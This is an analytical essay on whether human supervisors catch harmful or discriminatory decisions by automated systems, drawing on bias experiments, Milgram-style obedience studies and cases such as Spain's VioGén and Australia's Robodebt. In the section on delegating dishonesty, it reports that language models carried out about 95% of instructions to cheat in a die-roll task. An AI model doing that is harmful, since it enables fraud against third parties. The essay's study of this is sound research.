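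*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a study by the EU Policy Lab at the Joint Research Centre, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment clearly supports the first claim. The second is true of the fair AI, because participants put a nationality bias back into decisions that the AI would have made without one. But the generic AI would probably have discriminated more if it had made every choice itself, because it strongly favoured men and people often ignored it. The professionals weakened its bias only by disregarding its advice in general.

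Of the three explanations, a shared bias fits the gender result worst, because professionals choosing alone favoured women and the generic AI moved them towards men. Some participants may have skimmed the warning, but it is more likely that many saw the bias and accepted it, because the plus and minus signs appeared at every choice and the researchers had screened out people who misunderstood the task. Participants also had a small financial reason to accept it. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% compared with 85%), and most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI than they did by using their own judgement.

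The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held workshops with them. The volunteers distinguished their own biases from those of their company and of society. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well.

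Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude was among 1,411 people, and they were explaining their choices after the fact. Still, their answers describe a failure that no dashboard would fix, since someone who considers fairness a matter for company policy can recognise discrimination and see no reason to stop it. Similarly, Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty when they go along with a biased algorithm.

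### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

Participants in an American experiment had no warning of bias, and they followed the software much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Half the occupations paid well, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and half paid poorly, such as housekeeper and usher.

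In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Their names and memberships of student and heritage associations indicated their race. The researchers gave these four candidates work histories that a separate panel had rated similarly for quality. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which the participant chose him. Every remaining shortlist therefore had either a White or a non-White majority.

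Participants did their first round without AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral in one round, mildly biased in one and severely biased in one. To make the mild bias realistic, the researchers based it on actual language models, which they found preferred White candidates about three quarters of the time. They also created a version with this bias reversed. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants chose a White majority.

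| AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Mildly favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mildly favour non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's recommendations were mildly biased, participants' preferences were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted severely biased recommendations slightly, but still chose the group the AI favoured in 85% to 91% of rounds. A few differences between the mildly biased and unbiased conditions were not statistically significant, but the overall pattern is clear.

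However, participants had almost no way to detect the bias. Software that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six, so a single all-White recommendation is weak evidence of discrimination. Three in a row would be strong evidence, since chance would produce them only one time in 216, but each participant saw just one round of severe bias. Participants also had no particular reason to look for racial patterns, because Wilson and colleagues had told them the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's and made decisions more efficient.

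Because the candidates were about equally good, participants could also follow the AI without passing over someone better, and could sensibly treat its recommendation as a tie-breaker. This may be why they followed the AI much more closely than the European professionals did, whose applicants differed in education, income and interview scores. The experiment is good evidence that people will follow biased recommendations when candidates are otherwise hard to separate, which is common enough in hiring. It doesn't show that they would reject a clearly stronger candidate on an AI's recommendation.

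A shared bias can't explain the results, because similar participants favoured White or non-White candidates depending on the recommendations. But the experiment can't distinguish people who missed the AI's bias from people who noticed it and went along. Wilson and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the AI. Even those who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates than when they had no AI. People with a low opinion of a system can evidently still be influenced by it. However, participants gave these ratings after making their choices, and some may have understated how much they had relied on the AI.

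### Taking an implicit-bias test first

Wilson and colleagues also had participants take an implicit association test, in which people press keys to sort words and pictures into categories as quickly as they can. If someone is quicker when "White" and "high status" share a key than when "Black" and "high status" do, the test records that they associate being White with high status. Many employers use such tests in training. Half of the participants took the test before screening the résumés and half took it afterwards.

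People who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. Their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher for well-paid jobs, and their preference for Asian candidates was about 13% lower for poorly paid jobs. But the evidence for this result is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the AI's recommendations. The order of the tasks significantly affected how differently participants treated well-paid and poorly paid jobs, but no individual comparison between people who took the test first and people who took it last was significant. The researchers also did not find that the test's effect depended on what the AI had recommended. The test may therefore have made people think harder about race in general without making them better at resisting biased recommendations.

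The scores did not predict anyone's choices. If the test did help, it probably did so by reminding people that stereotypes exist, and simply telling them this might work as well. Consistent with this, an earlier experiment by Jussupow and colleagues (2021), which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, found that only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI.

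### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People might also accept advice when it confirms a stereotype and doubt it when it doesn't, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. This would be particularly bad in a supervisor, who would correct the machine's mistakes about some groups and let through the same mistakes about others.

Selective adherence, in which advice sways a reviewer more for one group than for another, is easy to confuse with ordinary prejudice. Suppose that when software recommends rejection, a loan reviewer rejects 70% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants. If she would have rejected 40% and 20% of the same applicants without advice, the software has added 30 percentage points for each group. She is prejudiced, but the advice influences her equally for both groups. If she would have rejected 25% and 20% without advice,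 the software has added 45 points for minority applicants and 30 for majority applicants, so her adherence is selective.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In the first, participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment confirmed this and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and there was again no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from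 a person.

The third experiment tested civil servants, and the selective adherence seen in the second did not reappear. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, and it would mean that public attention can improve supervisors' judgement, at least for a while. But civil servants might always have behaved differently from the general public, or the effect in the second experiment might have been too fragile to replicate. We can't tell which explanation is right because no civil servants were tested before the scandal.

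Gaudeul and colleagues report in their conference paper that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But they also found that professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as strongly with either AI as with none. Someone who prefers men will often agree with an AI that favours men simply because he would have chosen the same people by himself. The AI seems to have shifted people's choices by about the same amount whatever they preferred, which suggests shared bias rather than selective adherence in the strict sense.

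Drawing on work by the economist T. A. Khan, Gaudeul and colleagues explain how unbiased AI advice could make discrimination more precise by removing errors that sometimes help the person discriminated against. Suppose a manager hires a man unless the woman is better by at least two points. The woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6. An accurate, unbiased AI reports these scores, and the manager hires the man. Without the AI, the manager has to guess, and might put the woman at 8 and the man at 5, a gap large enough for her to get the job. If this had happened in the experiment, professionals' preferences would have had more influence with the fair AI than without it, but their influence was no greater.

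The résumé results give little support to selective adherence either. For well-paid jobs, recommending only White candidates, which fit the stereotype, shifted participants' choices 41 percentage points from those made without AI. Recommending only non-White candidates shifted them 40 points the other way. Participants who said the recommendations were not important to them showed almost the reverse of selective adherence. Their choices shifted by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotype, but by 49.3% when the bias went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily and can then discount it. Some participants may also have guessed that the study was about racism and favoured non-White candidates to be safe.

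### Advised decision-makers and monitors

Gaudeul and colleagues call their professionals overseers, but all of these participants were operators, like the child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County. The difference between operators and monitors matters less in the résumé experiment, where participants followed the recommendations so closely that the software was nearly choosing for them, than it does for the European professionals, who often didn't follow the recommendations. Monitors could find discrimination either easier or harder to judge than operators do. A monitor who reviews a month of rankings can count how many women reached the top ten, which nobody could do from a single set of résumés. But a monitor who checks finished decisions one at a time may never see the rejected candidates next to the successful ones, and would then have even less information than the participants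 had.

A bigger limitation is that neither experiment gave participants a way to refuse. They had to choose one applicant from every pair for a job or loan, and three from every set of résumés for interviews. A professional who objected to the generic AI could ignore it for 12 choices, but could not switch it off or report it. Correcting one ranking from a discriminatory system doesn't protect the next woman it ranks, so stopping the system would protect more people.

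Ignoring the AI was also much easier than refusing a decision at work, yet the European professionals did not ignore it more often when they knew that it discriminated. Supervisors who must take the harder step of refusing a decision seem unlikely to do better, unless their employer has made it clear that stopping discrimination is part of the job.

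## Whether distance from the act makes people less willing to refuse

A supervisor who recognises a harmful decision still has to see stopping it as her job, which may be harder when a machine carries it out. A benefits officer who signs the letter ending a man's payments can hardly deny that she ended them. If software sends the letter while she watches, she can tell herself that the software did it, even though she could have stopped it.

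This suggests an argument that supervisors refuse less often than operators:

1. People refuse less often when someone else performs the harmful act.
2. When a person supervises an automated system, the machine performs the harmful act.
3. So supervisors refuse less often than operators would.

There is fairly good evidence that people are less likely to refuse when someone else performs the act, at least when an authority is urging them to go along with it. But a supervisor of an automated system watches a machine rather than a person, and her official instructions are to prevent harm. The evidence applies to her only if these differences don't matter.

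### Milgram's helpers

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he told them was a memory study at Yale University. Each participant played a teacher, who tested a learner on word pairs and gave him a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The shock generator had 30 switches and went up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When participants hesitated, the experimenter urged them to continue. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported that 26 of 40 participants continued to the last switch and 14 stopped before reaching it.

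Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment, most of them with 40 participants. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) compiled the results in *Meta-Milgram* and checked them against his handwritten data sheets. The version closest to supervision is condition 13, in which the participant read out the word pairs while another person, secretly working for Milgram, pressed the switches.

| Version of the experiment | Continued to 450 volts |
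|---|---|
| Baseline: participant presses the switches and hears the learner cry out | 25 of 40 |
| Another person presses the switches (condition 13) | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers press the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers defy the experimenter | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
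| Participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

The number of participants who refused to go on fell from 15 of 40 to 3 of 40 when someone else pressed the switches. The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 47 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

However, the person at the switches was also a companion who obeyed without complaint, and some participants may have stayed because nobody else objected. In the version with two obedient fellow teachers, participants still pressed the switches themselves, and 29 continued to the end, 4 more than in the baseline. Obedient company might therefore explain about 4 of the 12 extra people who continued in condition 13. The other 8 or so may have continued because they weren't pressing the switches themselves.

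Haslam and colleagues also combined 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, in one statistical model. An indirect role predicted obedience even after they accounted for the other things Milgram had varied. But only condition 13 included an indirect role, so the finding still rests on 40 people. None of the ten social psychology textbooks they checked mentioned it.

In 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann published an experiment that compared transmitters, who passed on the order to give a shock, with executants, who delivered it. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) cites it as evidence that people obey harmful orders more readily when they only relay them.

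Distance from the victim also makes a difference. Milgram's participants were less obedient when the learner sat in the same room, and less still when they had to hold his hand to a plate. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes an experiment that stopped at 150 volts, in which some participants taught the learner before testing him. Nine of these 40 refused to finish, compared with 4 of the 40 who only tested him. This difference could be due to chance, although the participants who had taught the learner needed significantly more prompts from the experimenter. Most supervisors never meet the people affected by a decision, which may make refusing harder. But an operator who decides cases from the same files is just as far from those people, so this distance can't explain why a supervisor would refuse less often than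 an operator.

### Why Milgram's participants continued

Psychologists disagree about how much to trust these results. Some participants suspected that the shocks were fake. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) cites a reanalysis of Milgram's records in which these sceptics gave stronger shocks on average than the believers. Recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his script. If participants found condition 13 less convincing than the baseline, or the experimenter pushed them harder, then who pressed the switch might explain little of the difference between the two conditions.

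Researchers also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they entered an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes and regards that person as responsible for the outcome. Stephen Reicher and colleagues argue in *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012) that participants identified with the experimenter and actively worked towards his goals. Others suggest that people were afraid to confront the experimenter face to face.

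These explanations lead to different predictions about supervisors. If Milgram was right, supervisors will refuse less often when they see themselves as one part of someone else's procedure. If Reicher and colleagues are right, it matters more whether supervisors believe in the system's purpose, and those who do would be just as reluctant to refuse. If people mainly fear confrontation, refusal will depend on whether supervisors have to defy somebody in person.

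Grzyb and Dolinski favour the agentic state as an explanation, though they acknowledge evidence against it. After the experiment, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Those who disobeyed held themselves mainly responsible. But those who obeyed gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves, which is surprising if they had handed it over to him. They might have felt less responsible while they were pressing the switches.

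Götz and colleagues asked people to drop live beetles into a coffee grinder and switch it on. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. In the first experiment, 22 of 23 people complied when the experimenter told them to, but only 7 of 22 did when he also reminded them that the decision was theirs. In a second experiment, people who complied reported more agency and responsibility after apparently killing the beetles than after destroying other objects. So people can obey a harmful order and still feel responsible for the result. These participants worked the grinder themselves, though, and someone who had only watched might have felt less responsible.

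Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis as evidence that fear of confrontation makes people less willing to refuse. It grouped the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. On average, about 55% of participants continued to the end in versions that required a clash, compared with 11% in the others. Some of the versions without a clash also lacked an order to increase the shocks, so the gap probably overstates the effect of fear. But if fear matters at all, many supervisors should find it easier to refuse than Milgram's participants did, since clicking a reject button doesn't involve defying anyone to their face. Refusing would be harder for a supervisor who has to phone a manager and explain her decision.

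People are also more willing to refuse when they see others refuse. When two fellow teachers defied the experimenter, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. Milgram (1965) argued in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* that the group had freed people to act on their own values. A supervisor who works alone with a machine has no colleague who might refuse first.

### Ordering shocks through a person or a robot

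Milgram's helpers watched a person press the switches, so his results don't show whether people react the same way when a machine presses them. Caspar and colleagues tested this using real, mildly painful shocks. Participants came in pairs and took turns being the victim and giving the orders. The person giving orders pressed a button for "shock" or "no shock", and an agent then pressed the matching button on a second box. The agent was either a human working for the researchers or a simple robot that did not look like a person. A live video showed whether the victim's hand twitched.

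Participants did 60 trials in each of three roles. As commanders of a human and as commanders of a robot, they decided freely whether to order each shock. As intermediaries, they had to relay the experimenter's orders to a human agent, and half of those orders were to give a shock. They earned €0.05 per shock in every role. Afterwards, they rated how responsible they had felt for the outcomes. The researchers ran this design first with 40 people in a brain scanner, including 38 in the behavioural results, and then with 48 people wearing scalp electrodes.

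| | Commanding a human | Commanding a robot | Relaying orders to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks per 60 trials, scanner study | 24.34 | 24.13 | 24.63 (30 ordered) |
| Felt responsibility, scanner study | 81% | 82% | 56% |
| Shocks per 60 trials, electrode study | 22.46 | 22.56 | 27.54 (30 ordered) |
| Felt responsibility, electrode study | 76% | 86% | 56% |

Commanders ordered almost exactly as many shocks through the robot as through the human. In the electrode study, they felt about 11 points more responsible when they used the robot, while the scanner study found no clear difference. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders can share responsibility with a human agent, but not with a simple robot, because it has no intentions of its own. If so, supervisors might feel more responsible when they hand a harmful act to a machine than when they hand it to a colleague. People might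 treat software that explains its decisions in fluent sentences more like a colleague than like a robot that presses buttons.

Intermediaries in the scanner study relayed 24.63 of the 30 shocks they were supposed to, or 82%, whereas commanders chose a shock on about 40% of trials. Both groups were equally far from the switch, but only the intermediaries had orders, so the difference comes from the orders rather than distance. The orders probably also explain why the intermediaries felt less responsible.

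The average of 82% also doesn't show how unevenly the refusals were spread. Only 10 of the 40 people in the scanner study said they had deliberately refused to relay shocks. If they account for nearly all of the missing shocks, each refused about 20 of the 30 orders on average, while almost everyone else relayed every order. An organisation with several supervisors might likewise get most of its refusals from a few people.

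### Whether people feel that they caused the outcome

The responsibility ratings depend on what participants were willing to admit, so researchers also use a measure that is harder to fake. It assesses the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome by one's own action. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People estimate a shorter delay when they moved voluntarily than when something else moved them, such as a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement. Psychologists call this intentional binding and take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

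Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used this method with 36 women and analysed the results of 35. The women worked in groups of three and took turns as commander, agent and victim. Sometimes the agent decided for herself whether to shock the victim while the commander watched, and sometimes the commander told her what to do. Every participant estimated the delay between the agent's key press and the tone, even when someone else had pressed the key.

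| Role | Average estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 437 milliseconds |
| Agent following orders | 487 milliseconds |
| Commander giving orders | 477 milliseconds |
| Commander watching an agent who chooses freely | 475 milliseconds |

On this measure, agents felt less agency when they followed orders, and commanders felt no more agency over a shock they had ordered than over one they had only watched. Yet when the researchers asked them directly, commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5%, not significantly below the 89% reported by agents who chose freely. Agents who followed orders reported 41%. Distance from the act may therefore weaken people's feeling of having caused something without making them deny responsibility for it.

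This experiment also tests fairly directly whether people do more harm when someone else carries it out. Participants gave 29.23 shocks in 60 trials when they chose and pressed the key themselves, and ordered 31.57 when they chose and somebody else pressed it. The difference of about 4 percentage points is barely statistically significant. It also may not be due to distance, because a shock ordered by the commander earned money for both her and the agent, so some commanders may have ordered a few more out of generosity to the agent.

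In the 2022 electrode study, delay estimates did not differ between commanders and intermediaries, although felt responsibility differed by at least 20 points. Commanders who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks (a correlation of −0.39), and so did those with a stronger sense of agency. But ordering shocks could itself lower felt responsibility, since someone who has just ordered 50 shocks for money has a reason to play down her responsibility. The correlation therefore does not show that making supervisors feel responsible would lead them to refuse more harm.

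### Brain responses to the victim's pain

The electrodes recorded electrical activity in the brain through the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Caspar and colleagues compared this activity when participants saw the victim receive a shock with their activity when they saw no shock. They took a larger difference as a sign that a participant was processing the victim's pain more strongly. About four tenths of a second after the tone, the difference was 8.5 microvolts when participants commanded a robot, compared with 5.1 when they commanded a human and 5.4 when they relayed orders.

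The victim's hand moved only when there was a shock, so participants may have been reacting to the movement. A third study, with 31 people, therefore compared a painful shock with a painless one that also made the hand twitch. The agent was always a robot. Commanders again responded more strongly than intermediaries, at 4.2 microvolts versus 2.

These results fit the idea that people can't pass responsibility to a robot as easily as to a person, but they are weak evidence about refusal. Participants who commanded a robot ordered no fewer shocks, even though their brains responded more strongly. The size of this response also didn't predict how many shocks a commander ordered, although slightly later responses did.

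The samples were small, and the brain data exclude many of the people who were most reluctant to hurt anyone. The electrode study had usable EEG data from 30 of its 48 participants, and the third study compared 20 of its 31. To compare shock trials with no-shock trials, the researchers needed people who had chosen plenty of both. They left out 12 people from the brain scans and 11 from the electrode study's EEG analysis for giving too few shocks.

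The scans showed no significant differences between commanding a human, commanding a robot and relaying orders, but with 23 usable participants, the study could reliably detect only very large differences. Caspar and colleagues also compared the scans with those from an earlier study in which participants pressed the shock button themselves. Some brain areas associated with empathy and social perception were more active in the people who had pressed the button. This suggests that performing the act itself has an effect, but the comparison is between different people in different studies, and activity in a brain region is an uncertain guide to what someone feels.

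### Delegating dishonesty to AI

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people avoid applying their moral standards to what they do. They might tell themselves that an authority is responsible, or avoid finding out what harm they have caused. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether machines make this easier. Their participants saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying.

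In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had software report for them. Some of those using software specified what it should report for each possible roll, others chose a set of example reports to train it on, and others set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who specified rules, 50% of those who chose training examples and 15% of those who set the dial. A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same pattern among those who did.

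The software did the reporting in all three of these groups, so distance from the act can't explain why honesty ranged from 75% to 15% between them. Honesty was 20 percentage points lower with explicit rules than with self-reporting, and distance may have caused some or all of that difference. Honesty fell another 60 points as the instructions became vaguer, which let people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one.

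The 15% figure may make people who used the dial look more dishonest than they were. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues report that their main findings also held when they measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the real ones.

A person who sets a goal gives a vague instruction before anything has happened, profits if the software cheats, and never has to look at a particular lie. A monitor, by contrast, usually gains nothing from a harmful decision, and if she has noticed it, she can't claim she didn't know what the machine would do. The closest she could come to the goal-setter's position would be to avoid looking. A benefits supervisor who suspects that some rejections are unfair could approve them all as a batch without opening the files. If the delegation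 results apply to supervisors at all, they suggest that some will avoid noticing harm, rather than notice it and let it happen.

Other experiments suggest that delegating to a machine doesn't always make people behave worse. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that participants who gave written instructions for the die-roll task asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%, a small difference. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that payoffs were about the same whether or not participants might be dealing with an AI that someone had secretly delegated to. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports more cooperation when people delegate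 to artificial agents in a game where a group risks losing money if its members contribute too little. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people who delegated a giving decision to another human tended to choose the least generous delegates, so people can use a human delegate as cover for selfishness too.

Replacing a human operator with a machine can lead to more harm even if supervisors behave the same way. In the studies by Köbis and colleagues, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Companies have since replaced these models, and the newer ones may refuse more often.

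Suppose human operators carry out 40% of harmful instructions, and a supervisor stops 30% of what they carry out. Then 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the harmful instructions take effect. If a machine that carries out 95% of them replaces the operators, and the supervisor still stops 30%, then 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5% take effect. To keep the figure at 28%, she would have to stop about 71% of the machine's harmful actions, more than twice the share she stopped before. The same concern arises in armies, where soldiers who can refuse orders are a check on their commanders.

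### Where supervisors differ from helpers and commanders

The helpers in Milgram's condition 13 had the job of reading out words and no duty to protect the learner, and the only authority in the room wanted the shocks to continue. A supervisor's job is to stop harm, which could make up for her distance from the act. When the experimenter let participants choose the shock level, only 1 in 40 went to the maximum, so having the equipment evidently wasn't enough to make most people do so.

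But a duty in a job description may have little effect if the supervisor believes her employer wants something else. The European professionals interviewed about the discriminatory AI, for example, put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A supervisor whose manager complains about every delay is in a similar position to a participant in Milgram's experiment with the experimenter standing behind him.

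The commanders studied by Caspar and colleagues are also a poor model for supervisors, because they started the harm themselves and earned money from it. The intermediaries are a better model, at least for supervisors whose approval the system needs, because these supervisors also receive a decision from elsewhere and pass it on to something that carries it out. If a supervisor treats the software's output as an instruction from her institution, she may behave like the intermediaries, who relayed 82% of ordered shocks in one study. She might refuse much more often if she treats the output as a draft to judge, since she would then have a commander's freedom without the financial reason to do harm.

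None of these experiments gave a monitor a veto over a machine that was hurting a real person. The nearest case is the commander who watched in the 2018 experiment, but she could not stop the shocks. In the other roles, the harm depended on something the participant did, such as reading the next word pair, pressing a button or setting a dial. A supervisor with only a veto might find it easier to allow a shock by doing nothing than to order one, even if she is no further from the act.

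An experiment could separate the effects of distance and inaction by randomly assigning people to press the shock button themselves, approve a machine's choices, or hold a veto over those choices. Everyone would get the same pay, and nobody would urge them to continue. The machine should be no better at the task than the participants, so that they don't go along with it simply because they trust its judgement. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) took this precaution by programming its algorithm to match the performance of the people in the room. If approvers refused fewer shocks than people pressing the button, distance from the act would be the likely reason. If people with a veto refused fewer still, it would suggest that doing nothing makes harm easier to accept, since they would be no further from the act than the approvers.

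## How often supervisors overrule systems at work, and what it costs them

People in experiments can usually refuse with few consequences, because they are judging a single case and won't have to explain their decision to a manager later. A supervisor at work who overrules a system may have to carry out extra interviews, get a superior's permission, or defend herself if the system turns out to have been right. Records from police stations, job centres, child-welfare hotlines and courts show that how often supervisors overrule systems under these conditions varies widely. Spanish police change about one risk rating in 20, while child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania went against about a third of a tool's strongest recommendations.

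Most of these people are operators on paper, but their institutions rely on them to catch the software's mistakes.

### Risk ratings for domestic violence in Spain

Since 2007, Spain's Interior Ministry has used software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. A police officer interviews her, consults witnesses and records, and fills in a questionnaire. A formula weighs the answers and produces one of five ratings, from negligible to extreme. A low rating brings little more than follow-up calls, while an extreme rating brings police protection around the clock. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers can raise the rating by hand if they think the danger is greater.

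Supervisors rarely overrule systems at work. Officials quoted in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) said that Spanish police accept the VioGén system's risk rating about 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, gives the same figure, taken from a 2014 study. Either officers' habits barely changed in ten years, or the officials were repeating an old number. Eticas describes the figure as the share of officers who leave ratings unchanged, but it is a share of cases, so every officer might change one rating in 20, or a few might change many while the rest never change any.

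Officers override 5% of ratings, which limits how many dangerously low ratings they can have corrected. According to the ministry's figures, 83% of active cases have one of the two lowest ratings, and 8% of women rated negligible and 14% of women rated low report being harmed again. So out of 1,000 women, about 830 get one of these ratings, and between 66 and 116 of them report being harmed again. Officers change about 50 of the 1,000 ratings. Even if every change raised the rating of a woman who would otherwise have been rated negligible or low and harmed again, officers would have caught only 30% to 43% of the ratings that were too low. The real share is probably much smaller, since no officer raises only the right ratings. However, some of the later attacks may have been impossible to foresee, so a low rating followed by an attack was not necessarily a mistake.

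The New York Times also found judicial reviews of 98 women who were killed after an assessment. Of these women, 55 (56%) had a negligible or low rating, compared with 83% of active cases, so the ratings seem to contain some information about who is in most danger. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, or involved a different partner. It also credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%.

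One of the women was Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. An officer went through 35 yes-or-no questions with her, VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. According to a police report, she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the newspaper that nobody interviewed them. She later won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police wouldn't do anything because of the low rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report.

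The officer who accepted Hemid's rating had little to compare it with, because the formula used the answers the officer had just entered. If an officer doesn't speak to the neighbours, she doesn't learn what they heard, and the rating can't reflect it. She usually has to investigate further to find out that a rating is too low, and many officers have no time for that. In some places, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women, which leaves less than 24 minutes of a 40-hour week for each of them, including phone calls, patrols and paperwork. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the ratings less when their workload grows.

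Officers also get little credit for a correct override. If an officer raises a rating and the woman is never attacked, nobody can tell whether the protection saved her or she never needed it, but the cost of the patrols is obvious.

Judges, who are supposed to provide a second check, also see the rating. In 2016, police recorded a negligible risk for Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband had punched and choked her. The next day, a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state.

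The ministry is still revising the system. In 2025 it introduced VioGén 2, with a new assessment protocol from its security department (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). Officials told El País that they plan to add attempted strangulation and assaults during pregnancy to the risk factors (*El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo*, 2026). The director of the university team working on the update told El Español that the ministry's one red line was that an algorithm cannot decide by itself (*VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, 2026).

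In October 2026, the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). By December, the ministry was preparing a new protocol for the next government to introduce (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*). Better risk factors should reduce the number of ratings that are too low, but they won't give officers more time to question those that remain.

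### Managers who discourage overrides

Unlike Spanish police, Polish job counsellors sometimes lacked their superiors' permission to disagree with the software. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help a person received. Counsellors were formally in charge and could change the category.

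According to the EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), this power meant little because counsellors had too much work, too little training and no clear instructions on when or how to override a classification. The professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for the same kind of guidance. Some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

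Where a manager had banned overrides, a counsellor couldn't stop a wrongful classification however well she understood the case. A researcher might attribute such an office's low override rate to automation bias and recommend training, when the obstacle was the manager's ban.

An employer can also discourage refusals without forbidding them. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices based on the discrepancies. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but according to the same EDPS paper, many processed them without a proper check. Performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued rather than their accuracy. If such a target allowed 12 minutes per notice and checking a person's payslips took an hour, every proper check would put the employee four notices behind, even if she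 found nothing wrong.

Poland and Australia have stopped using these systems, and neither case shows what share of harmful decisions the supervisors caught. The European Data Protection Supervisor argues that the Australian employees had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but no incentive to do so.

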